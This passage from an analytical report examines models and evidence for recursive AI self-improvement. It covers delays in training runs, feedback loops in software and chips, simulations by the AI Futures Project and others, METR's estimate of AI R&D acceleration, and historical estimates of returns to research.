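Burtsev compares three hypothetical arrangements. Secretive laboratories have strong internal loops and a delay of 0.3 years. Open companies share advances freely, but with a delay of 0.5 years and 20 percent less effort. Rival blocs put in 20 percent more effort than the laboratories but learn from each other with a delay of a year. The blocs reach AGI first, after 9 years, compared with 9.75 for the companies and 10.4 for the laboratories. But the companies take only 2.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence, compared with 4.4 for the blocs and 6.1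 for the laboratories. Effort, delay and sharing all differ between the arrangements, so the results do not isolate the effect of delay, but they show that strong sharing can outweigh both a longer delay and less effort.

### Progress in rounds

Burtsev's delay is fixed, but in Ord's model AI progress comes in rounds that can differ in length. Round n takes a generation time Tₙ and adds a gain ΔAₙ to capability, which doesn't change between rounds. Ord asks when this process has a vertical asymptote, meaning that capability passes every finite level before some fixed date.

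His theorem gives two conditions, and both are necessary:

- The sum of all the generation times, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ and so on, is finite.
- The sum of all the gains, ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ and so on, is infinite.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and since each gain is finite, capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite sum, capability stays below a ceiling even after infinitely many rounds.

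Ord gives one example without an asymptote and one with. In the first, round n takes 1/n years, so the rounds last a year, six months, four months and so on. Each round multiplies capability A by 2^A, which is extraordinarily fast growth. But the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … years, has no limit, although it takes more than 12,000 rounds to reach ten years, so capability stays finite at any given time. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/n to capability. The rounds take about 101 years in total, but the gains still add up to infinity, so capability becomes infinite within that time even though each gain is smaller than the last.

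An asymptote therefore depends on how fast the rounds shorten, and large gains per round cannot make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. A doubling time that falls towards zero does not guarantee an asymptote, because the doubling time also falls towards zero when rounds stay the same length but bring ever larger gains.

### Growth without an asymptote

Growth can still be very fast when the generation time is fixed. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, add a delay to Jones's equation, so that AI labour depends on efficiency one delay earlier while the difficulty of finding ideas depends on current efficiency. They prove that any fixed delay D removes the asymptote, whatever the returns to research. If r is above 1, the logarithm of efficiency eventually grows exponentially at rate ln(r)/D, which matches Burtsev's limit.

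Their example uses an r of 1.39 and a delay of three months. Without the delay, efficiency would become infinite after about 17 months. With it, the logarithm of efficiency eventually doubles every 6.4 months. An AI system that had reached a thousand times its starting efficiency would reach a million times its starting efficiency 6.4 months later, and a trillion times 6.4 months after that.

Without a delay, self-sustaining acceleration and infinite growth occur together in Jones's equation. With a delay, self-sustaining acceleration still requires only that r is above 1, but infinite growth also requires the delay to shrink towards zero.

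Ord considers a slower path plausible, in which each round raises capability by a fixed percentage. Growth then speeds up only while the rounds get shorter, as AI takes over more of the work and they go from human to machine speeds. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential at a much higher rate than before, then levels off as AI nears some ceiling.

The two accounts differ over how much more a larger AI workforce can do in a round of fixed length. In Li and colleagues' model, a larger workforce achieves more in each three-month period, so growth keeps accelerating. If most of the work has to happen in sequence, extra researchers add little, and Ord's path is more likely.

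### How short training runs can get

The main delay in the software loop is the time it takes to train a new model, which is roughly three months and was growing until recently. In 2025, Epoch AI used data on 38 leading language models to estimate that training times had increased by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

This trend has an economic limit. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) argued that developers who start later can overtake a very long run by using better chips and algorithms, and put the limit at 14 to 15 months. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the limit at about 9 months, with a 90 percent range of 6 to 14, and expected developers to reach it around 2027.

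A simple calculation reproduces the 9 months. Suppose a training run must finish on a given date and keeps the chips and algorithms it started with. Chips and algorithms together improve at a rate g. Starting L years before the deadline gives L years of training, but multiplies the effectiveness of each year by e^(−gL). The product, L × e^(−gL), is largest when L is 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and computing power per dollar 1.35-fold, so g is about 1.4 a year and the best length is 8.6 months.

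The calculation also suggests that the software loop would shorten its own delay. If AI researchers made algorithms improve at ten times that rate, the best run length would fall to about one month. Longer runs would be wasteful because their methods would be out of date before the runs finished.

Developers would still have to give up some model improvement to shorten training runs. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, points out that they can use a twofold gain in training efficiency either to make a better model or to train an equally good one in half the time. By its central estimate, software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To halve training time as well, developers need a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. In a more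 extreme case, where one doubling would otherwise double the pace, they would need two.

The effect is larger if automation arrives before developers have shortened their runs. Forethought's simple simulation starts with full automation and software that doubles roughly every month. The table shows how many months pass before software becomes infinite in the model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
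|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining at least doubles the time in every row, and more than triples it when the first run takes 100 days. These figures all depend on training getting faster without limit. Ord's theorem implies that a minimum length for training runs would rule out the infinite endpoint, so the table is better evidence about relative delays than about dates. Training time is also harder to halve if developers cannot spread the work over enough chips.

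### Improving a model without retraining it

Developers can avoid much of this delay by improving an existing model. They can train it further after the main run, make it cheaper to operate, or improve the software that lets it use tools. In a Forethought note, Davidson treats such gains as immediate and concludes that they might allow an explosion in less than ten months even if full training runs still took three months. Li and colleagues' proof does not rule out an asymptote in this case, because it applies only when all the feedback passes through the delay.

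How much these quick improvements matter depends on how far they can go. Ord notes that the generation times of different loops range from decades, for a successor to the most advanced chipmaking technology, to seconds, for changes to the software around a model. But the shortest loops cover only a small part of AI research. An AI system that repeatedly redesigned its own tools without changing the underlying model would probably soon run out of improvements. In Burtsev's terms, such a loop has a very short delay but a frontier that hardens quickly, so its R may soon fall below 1.

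Each newly trained model could then make further gains from the quick loops possible. Those loops would contribute most of the progress just after a new model arrived, and the slower training loop would determine the rate of progress once their gains ran out. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far developers can get without full retraining. Ord suggests that governments require the leading companies to report their current generation times, especially for the main training run and for the reinforcement learning that follows, in which a model learns from attempts that a program can check.

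## What simulations and expert forecasts show

The models above show when feedback can sustain acceleration and how delays slow it. Simulations also estimate when these effects would occur. They combine returns to research, compute and the spread of automation in one program, which the modeller runs many times with different parameters. Most simulations of automated AI research include the software loop but omit or simplify the loops that run through chips and money. A simulation cannot show that a loop it omits would dominate, so these simulations are mainly evidence about the software loop.

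### Models built around compute

Tom Davidson published an early simulation of this kind in 2023. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Davidson based his estimate of the effective compute needed for AGI on comparisons with the human brain.

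The simulation divides software and hardware research into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute rises. A key parameter is how much more effective compute AI needs to do all of the tasks than to do 20 percent of them. The amount of research depends on the share of tasks that AI does, the compute for experiments and the compute that runs AI workers. An equation from the same family as Jones's then converts this research into higher efficiency, which raises effective compute again.

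Suppose the gap is 10,000-fold and effective compute grows tenfold a year. Without feedback, AI would cross the gap in four years. If feedback raised growth to 100-fold a year after the first two years, the crossing would take three years in total. In a model like this, growing budgets and human research drive most of the progress at first. The software and chip-technology loops gain strength as AI takes over the remaining tasks.

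Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) takes the same approach to AGI and automation, but adds an investment loop by modeling an economy where investment responds to what AI can earn. Under the model's median parameters, AGI arrives in 2034.

Davidson's model, run with his own settings, gave AGI in 2040, according to the AI Futures Project. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts its median at 2043, ten years earlier than the median of the model it built on. If AI's contribution to research explains that whole difference, feedback shortened a 30-year wait by about a third.

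Compute and algorithms have both advanced faster than Davidson expected. With newer data, his simulation gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Most of this change probably has little to do with feedback loops, because Astral Codex Ten judged that AI's self-improvement had barely begun to have effects. Davidson mainly underestimated how fast people would buy chips and find better algorithms.

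### Software progress on fixed chips

In 2025, Davidson and Thomas Houlden modelled what happens after AI has automated AI research. They held compute fixed, so only the growing difficulty of research counteracts the software loop. Davidson and colleagues report the model's central estimate of r as 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. This estimate covers new capabilities as well as efficiency gains, and includes a reduction for limited experimental compute. On the log test, the software loop dominates at the central value, but the balancing loop dominates at the bottom of the range.

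Chan and colleagues used a similar model to calculate how quickly progress could speed up. They average historical estimates from three subfields of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. AI does all the research, and research labour rises in proportion to software quality. The calculation then has four steps:

1. The growth rate of software quality is proportional to its level raised to the power λ − β, or 0.39.
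2. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long.
3. The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace for training efficiency. Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

After about a year and a half, AI research would make as much progress in about five weeks as it made in a year at the 2026 pace. On the log test, the software loop accounts for 58 percent of the feedback, and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas accounts for 42 percent. These shares stay the same because the exponents are fixed. In reality, the shares must eventually change, since r has to fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits.

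The date is more sensitive to the parameter values than the direction is. A λ of 1.40 is above the usual ceiling of 1 and means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by about 2.6. If λ and β fall by the same proportion, their ratio r stays the same, but the speed-up takes longer because its timing depends on the difference between them. The table shows the calculation for other values, always with a first doubling of 4.5 months.

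| Case | λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| Same r, lower λ | 1 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 23 months |
| Same r, much lower λ | 0.5 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 91% | 44 months |
| Davidson and Houlden, high r | 1 | 0.28 | 3.6 | 61% | 10 months |
| Davidson and Houlden, central r | 1 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 89% | 37 months |
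| Davidson and Houlden, low r | 1 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 283% | never |

In the first row, software quality becomes infinite only about two months after progress reaches ten times its starting pace, so the tenfold figure comes from near the point where the equation stops making sense. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down in the limit and that economists have tested them only against growth of a few percent a year. The models also leave out shortages of compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and the time training runs take.

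Their calculation is conservative in one respect, because it starts from the recent pace of progress and includes no jump when AI takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate elsewhere in the paper that such a jump could be large. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models produce) a day. A day's work by one researcher takes roughly 500,000 tokens, so the company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. How much the AI workforce could achieve depends mainly on how many experiments it could run, which the calculation does not account for.

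### Coding first, then research taste

The AI Futures Model, a simulation by the AI Futures Project, covers experiments in more detail. It separates coding skill, which turns ideas into experiments, from research taste, which covers choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, and 5 of them lead to improvements. Once its staff can write code for all 100, faster coding adds nothing. Better taste in choosing experiments could raise the number of useful ones from 5 to 10, doubling the pace of progress with the same chips. Scarce compute therefore weakens the part of the software loop that runs through coding much more than the part that runs through taste.

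*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the simulation into three stages. The first ends when AI can replace a company's entire coding staff. In the original version, the date when this happens depended on METR's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. The modellers extended the trend to the horizon they guessed would be enough to fully automate coding. They then moved the date later to account for slower growth in compute and staff, and earlier to account for AI's help with research.

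The second stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher's taste and can do all AI software research. Its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste is when coding is first automated, and how quickly that taste improves.

In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. Coding matters less and less because compute limits the number of experiments. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends mostly on how quickly AI's research taste improves and how quickly useful experiments get harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without better coding or more chips. The modellers call this a "taste-only singularity". In other runs the acceleration fades, and AI needs more compute to reach superintelligence.

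The simulation includes growth in a company's compute, but not AI's effect on that growth through chip research, chip production or automation of the wider economy. It also has no separate limit for data, which improves in step with algorithms. The software loop is therefore the only one of the four feedback loops that can dominate in the simulation. Still, software accounted for most of the progress towards AGI in most runs that included growing compute.

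Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, adjusted the results for these omissions. With his parameters, the simulation gave a 26 percent chance that AI would go from automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 43 percent chance within three years. He raised the one-year figure to 30 percent and the three-year figure to 60 percent. The missing hardware and economic loops were a major reason for the three-year increase. His adjustments suggest that those loops add little in the first year but could matter much more by the third, especially if better taste alone cannot sustain acceleration.

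In August 2026 the group changed how it sets the requirement for automated coding, because nobody knew which time horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite horizon does. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more methods, one based on company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up software engineers. The group prefers the second, which extrapolates the speed-up minus 1. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, that quantity is 0.5. Three doublings raise it to 4, which means engineers work five times as fast. The model uses revenue as a measure of AI's ability, so adding it did not add the investment loop.

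### The November 2026 update

Three months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) surprised the group by estimating that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of this acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. This matches attributing 80 percent of the doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7).

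Speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold is a larger effect than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on compute. If a 1 percent rise in research labour raised the pace of progress by only 0.5 percent, a 1.7-fold pace would require nearly three times as much labour. Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, with Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026.

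The group then used several methods to estimate when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The table shows four of the estimates.

| Method | Includes further speed-up from automation? | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress in research taste continues in a straight line | No | July or September 2027 |
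| Anthropic's recent rise in automation continues | No | Late 2027 |
| Speed-ups that staff report keep growing exponentially | No | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | Yes | February 2027 |

The first three methods extend a trend and assume the software loop gets no stronger, yet they reach the milestone by mid-2028. The short forecasts therefore don't depend on a future explosion, although recent trends already include any contribution from AI so far. The fourth method gives an earlier date partly because it includes further feedback. The AI in its runs also starts with better research taste, typically equal to a median human researcher's.

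Keeping only the runs that match the evidence is a sensible way to update a model if its parameters were wrong, but it is less reliable if its equations were wrong, because the surviving runs come from the extreme end of the original forecasts. Lifland and colleagues considered both kinds of error and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the model forecast later dates, because many of the runs that had passed the first filter were growing too fast.

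All of the update's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They put the chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. In August, even Kokotajlo gave only a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

METR's estimate was the biggest reason for the change, but it is uncertain. It concerns one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. At the bottom of METR's range, where overall progress is 1.3 times as fast, the same method would give a speed-up from AI of only about 1.2 times.

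In two other calculations, superintelligence arrives within about a year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extrapolates by assuming that the acceleration compounds. Davidson's toy model, which Lifland and colleagues also consulted, assumes that software feedback can sustain an intelligence explosion without more chips. These calculations show how fast the software loop could act if it dominated, but they aren't evidence that it does.

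### Expert odds for each loop

In March 2025, Davidson and colleagues estimated the odds that each loop would sustain acceleration by itself, drawing on different kinds of evidence. They gave the software loop about a 50 percent chance because estimates of its returns to research centre near 1.

For the chip-technology loop, which received 65 percent, the estimate of r starts at about 5, based on the history of computer hardware. That figure includes spending on equipment as well as people. If people's thinking accounts for 60 percent of the inputs, r for cognitive work alone is about 3. Better chips let developers train more capable models as well as run more copies, which might double r to 6. The estimate then falls to about 4 because research gets harder over time, and falls further to account for experts who think current chip technology is near its physical limits. It still stays comfortably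 above 1.

The argument for the chip-production loop, which received 80 percent, is mostly theoretical. If robots can build chip plants and more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as many of both in the same time. That puts r at 1, and any improvement in robot design pushes it higher. Scarce raw materials could lower r, but innovation has made up for past scarcity. The argument assumes robots can do all the physical work, so it can't be used to predict when the loop will close.

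Davidson and colleagues add up the loops' returns to judge their combined effect. They put the chance of acceleration at 75 percent for software and chip technology together, and at 90 percent for all three loops. If success in each loop were independent, and one successful loop were enough, the chances would be about 83 and 97 percent. Weak loops could also add up to a strong total, which would raise those figures further. Davidson and colleagues' estimates are lower because the loops share links, so they are likely to fail together. For example, all three would weaken if more intelligence did little for research.

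These odds are careful guesses, which Davidson and colleagues describe as rough. Each is the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration once AI does all of the loop's work. Chip production has the highest odds, but they expect that loop to close last, so software could still dominate for years beforehand.

Like the AI Futures Project's forecasts, the odds also exclude regulation and other human decisions to slow AI down. They therefore omit a political balancing loop, in which faster progress causes more harm, harm raises public concern, and governments respond by limiting AI. The strength of this loop would depend on how quickly governments respond. If limits took three years to pass and the software loop acted within months, much of the acceleration would happen before the political loop began to matter.

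### What AI researchers named as limits

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. They asked about the same feedback without giving the researchers a model. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth.

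Compute was the most commonly mentioned limit, raised in 11 interviews, compared with 5 for data. Some participants saw compute as an engineering problem that more chips would solve, while others thought physical limits could prevent an explosion. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, as the AI Futures Model does, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought recognising good ideas was the hard part, since AI can already produce plenty of ideas. One company researcher expected that human time would no longer hold progress back once a model could judge its own answers.

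The interviews also revealed a conflict between two reinforcing loops. Ten participants pointed out that chips serving customers cannot run AI researchers at the same time. One suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries, which would be a reason to keep the best models inside the company. Ten participants also mentioned financial pressure to release models, because companies need revenue and new investment. Keeping models internal strengthens the software loop immediately, while releasing them strengthens the investment loop and pays for more chips later. None of the software-only simulations can represent this choice, because they treat compute as given.

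In interviews, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, whereas academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers see unpublished progress, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and investors reward optimism. Academics said that their culture rewards criticism. The split therefore does not show which group is better informed.

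The numbers may not represent the whole field. Field and colleagues invited a non-random sample of 182 people and recruited ten of the participants through recommendations and professional contacts. The interviews also took place before AI wrote most of the code at leading companies, so a participant who named coding ability as a future milestone might answer differently a year later.

### How the forecasts have fared

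Forecasts of specific milestones have been wrong in both directions. The AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had reached about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By July the figure was closer to 75 percent. At the 65 percent pace, the transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before accounting for slower growth in compute and staff.

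By November, however, AI was speeding up research more than the scenario had predicted. Lifland and colleagues calculated that a 1.7-fold speed-up put this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. AI could be progressing more slowly on other measures and still be having a larger effect on research. In that case, AI of a given capability speeds up research more than the scenario assumed, and the software loop needs less capable AI to have the same effect. Alternatively, METR's estimate may be too high, or progress may have sped up sharply since July.

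The group's revisions suggest that it had underestimated this link. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the modellers expected less help from AI before that point. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November forecast then put a more demanding milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, in 2027. If METR is right, the extra help that the modellers had stopped expecting before full automation arrived within a year of the December model.

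Forecasters outside the group expected less acceleration. In a 2025 pilot survey, experts gave a 20 percent chance that the pace of AI progress would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have strong prediction records on many subjects, gave 8 percent. METR's central estimate for October 2026 is a doubling at one company, relative to a baseline period that *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives as March 2024 to October 2025. With more than two years left, 8 percent looks too low, although a doubling at one company does not establish how fast AI progress in general will be.

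## What historical data say about diminishing returns and compute

Davidson and Houlden's range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, covers both a slowdown and a very rapid acceleration. To narrow it, researchers need to know how fast software has improved and how fast research effort has grown, but both are hard to measure. Most of the data also come from years when computing power grew quickly, so they give only indirect evidence of what software research could achieve without new chips.

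### Dividing one growth rate by another

The usual way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. In Jones's equation, this ratio equals λ/β once both quantities grow at constant rates. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls this the "naive" method and recommends it only for rough calculations.

The ratio of efficiency growth to research staff growth can be far from the true r when growth is not steady. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, so r is 0.625, and research staff have long grown by 20 percent a year, compounded continuously. Efficiency then grows by 12.5 percent a year, and the ratio equals r. If staff growth jumps to 86 percent a year, efficiency growth takes years to catch up. The ratio drops to 0.15 and is only 0.33 three years later. If λ were 1 and r were the same, the ratio would be 0.50 after three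 years. Staff at leading AI companies have grown by about 86 percent a year since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so recent data could understate r.

More careful methods estimate λ and β separately, but they need longer records and a model of the random variation in progress. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the chess program Stockfish became much more efficient in 2020 after its developers added neural networks. Erdil and his co-authors also report that in many practical cases, no available measure of research input explains progress significantly better than assuming that research input has no effect.

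Estimates of r depend partly on whose work is counted. For a chess program, it could be the work of the few people who develop the best programs or of everyone who studies game-playing software. The narrower group usually grows faster in a new field because it starts out smaller. For AI, Tadepalli puts efficiency growth at 0.92 a year, compounded continuously, which multiplies efficiency by 2.5 each year. Dividing by the growth in staff at leading companies, 0.86 a year, gives an r of 1.07. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23 percent a year, which would give an r of about 4.4. If experimental compute also counts as a research input, total input at the leading companies grows by about 1.15 a year and r falls to 0.80.

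Estimates of efficiency growth vary just as widely. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research input both triple each year, which makes r equal to 1. The table shows the same calculation for the other growth rates they list.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | r if research input triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
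| Initial training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
| Initial training, published language models | 3-fold | 1.00 |
| All software improvements, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.14 |
| All software improvements, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.10 |

### The published estimates

Tadepalli compares his result with those of earlier studies. Forethought published two of them, Eth and Davidson's report on automated research and Davidson and Houlden's simulation in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). Epoch AI published another, Ho and Whitfill's article *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

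| Study | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Forethought, Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none | 1 to 4 |
| Forethought, Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
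| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Four of the six ranges include values on both sides of 1. The language-model estimate is the most relevant to current AI and also the highest, but its range starts just above 1. The studies share authors, data and methods, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be. Ho and Whitfill themselves warn that the debate rests on data and assumptions "shakier than most people realize".

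Davidson gives a reason to use a lower r if hardware is fixed. As computing power grew, researchers could try algorithms that work only at larger scales, where nobody had yet found the easy improvements. If hardware stopped growing, researchers would lose this source of easy improvements. A study by OpenAI avoids the problem by tracking the compute needed to reach one fixed level of image recognition. It finds that efficiency doubled every 16 months, compared with 9 months in Epoch AI's estimate. Since r is proportional to the growth rate of efficiency, using the slower figure would cut r by 44 percent.

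Past returns also cannot continue indefinitely. Davidson and Houlden assume that software could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI automates research before reaching its limits. They equate this to 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. Past values of r are weak evidence about research near those limits.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

All of these estimates treat research labour as a single quantity. Tadepalli, who objects that numbers cannot always replace ability, instead divides AI research into many tasks, some of which only humans can do. Let h be the share of tasks that only humans can do, H the number of human researchers, and N the amount of AI labour in human equivalents. The number of researchers and chips stays fixed, while better technology, A, has two effects:

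h = A^(−μ)

N = c·A^η.

The exponent μ (mu) measures gains in capability. If A rises by 1 percent, the share of tasks that need humans falls by μ percent. The exponent η is the efficiency elasticity from the earlier calculation, but here it applies only to tasks AI can already perform. The constant c depends on the number of chips. Research output R replaces labour in Jones's equation.

Research needs every task, so progress on one only partly makes up for a shortage on another. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ (unrelated to the σ in Burtsev's model), is therefore below 1. Tadepalli assumes that the company assigns people and chips to get the most research. If σ is 0.5, research output is

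R = 1 ÷ [(1 − h)²/N + h²/H].

This formula applies when AI labour is plentiful enough for every human to work on human-only tasks. Otherwise, some humans help with the automated tasks, and R is H + N. The table shows the result for 100 human researchers.

| Share of tasks only humans can do | AI labour | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 364 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 396 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 1,100 |
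| 5% | 10,000 | 8,677 |

Increasing AI labour tenfold raises research output by only 9 percent when humans must still do half the tasks. Reducing the human share to 5 percent without adding AI labour triples output, but the same AI labour must then cover almost all the tasks. Making both changes raises output 24-fold.

With unlimited AI labour, output would reach a ceiling of H × h^(−1/(1−σ)), which rises only as AI takes over more tasks. Tadepalli therefore calculates two returns to research:

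efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/[(1 − σ)β].

The software loop has two branches, and acceleration sustains itself only if the strength of each is above 1. The weaker branch sets the pace in the long run, so very rapid progress in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. Although the human share never reaches zero in this model, progress can still accelerate if that share shrinks quickly enough.

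### The data behind 3.45 and 1.07

Efficiency returns are the growth in efficiency divided by the growth in research staff. This gives 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate of 1.17 a year, based on the fall in the inference compute needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. The other half is split equally between estimates for language-model training (0.99), image recognition (0.92) and the part of training progress that does not depend on scale (0.09).

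Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead. He assumes AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year. He attributes 46 percent of this growth to software and the rest to more training compute.

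To turn a longer horizon into a share of automated work, he also needs to know how much research time goes into long tasks. He fits a Pareto distribution to METR's task lengths, weighted by the hours each task takes. In the long tail of this distribution, each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work. The fitted tail index, 1.31, puts this fraction at about 60 percent. With σ at 0.61,

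capability returns = (1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) = 3.45.

The fit depends on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. METR's tasks also have a clearer scope than most research and allow automatic scoring. Even so, capability returns stay above 1 if only the tail index changes. They are about 1.4 when the index is 0.52, the bottom of Tadepalli's range.

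He then drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that reflect the published evidence.

| Which returns are above 1 | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, and learning the other five inputs together would remove 24 percent. The rest depends on how the inputs combine. Both conditions held in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

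The 49 percent depends on the ranges and weights Tadepalli chose, and is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. If he had weighted the four efficiency estimates equally, average growth would have been 0.79 a year and the central efficiency returns 0.92, just below the threshold. With the inference estimate alone, the returns would have been 1.36. The data also cover a period when people did most of the research and computing power was growing, and the growth rates come from different years.

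The model might also be wrong. It treats an AI system with better research judgement than any human as merely more efficient, so it leaves out the "taste-only" acceleration in the AI Futures Model. It also omits experimental compute. The finding that efficiency is probably the weaker condition is more robust than the 49 percent figure, because it depends only on which of the two returns is lower.

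### Can researchers make up for scarce compute?

Researchers might compensate for a shortage of chips by designing better experiments. The extent depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and research compute. Labour can replace compute without limit if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, even infinite labour raises research effort only to a ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to Jones's equation. With fixed compute and an elasticity above 1, progress explodes if λ is greater than β, the same condition as before. At exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's weight in research must be greater than β. Below 1, an explosion requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Progress would then accelerate even with a fixed human staff, which they consider fairly implausible.

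The estimate of the elasticity is based on how companies responded to prices. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If a company then uses four times as much compute per employee, the elasticity is 2. If it uses only 41 percent more, the elasticity is 0.5. The method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of people and compute for a given amount of research.

Whitfill and Wu use 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, combining headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of training compute. One version of their analysis counts all research compute. The other counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest models, since a test on a small model may not show what works in a large one.

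| Sample or method | Elasticity with all research compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

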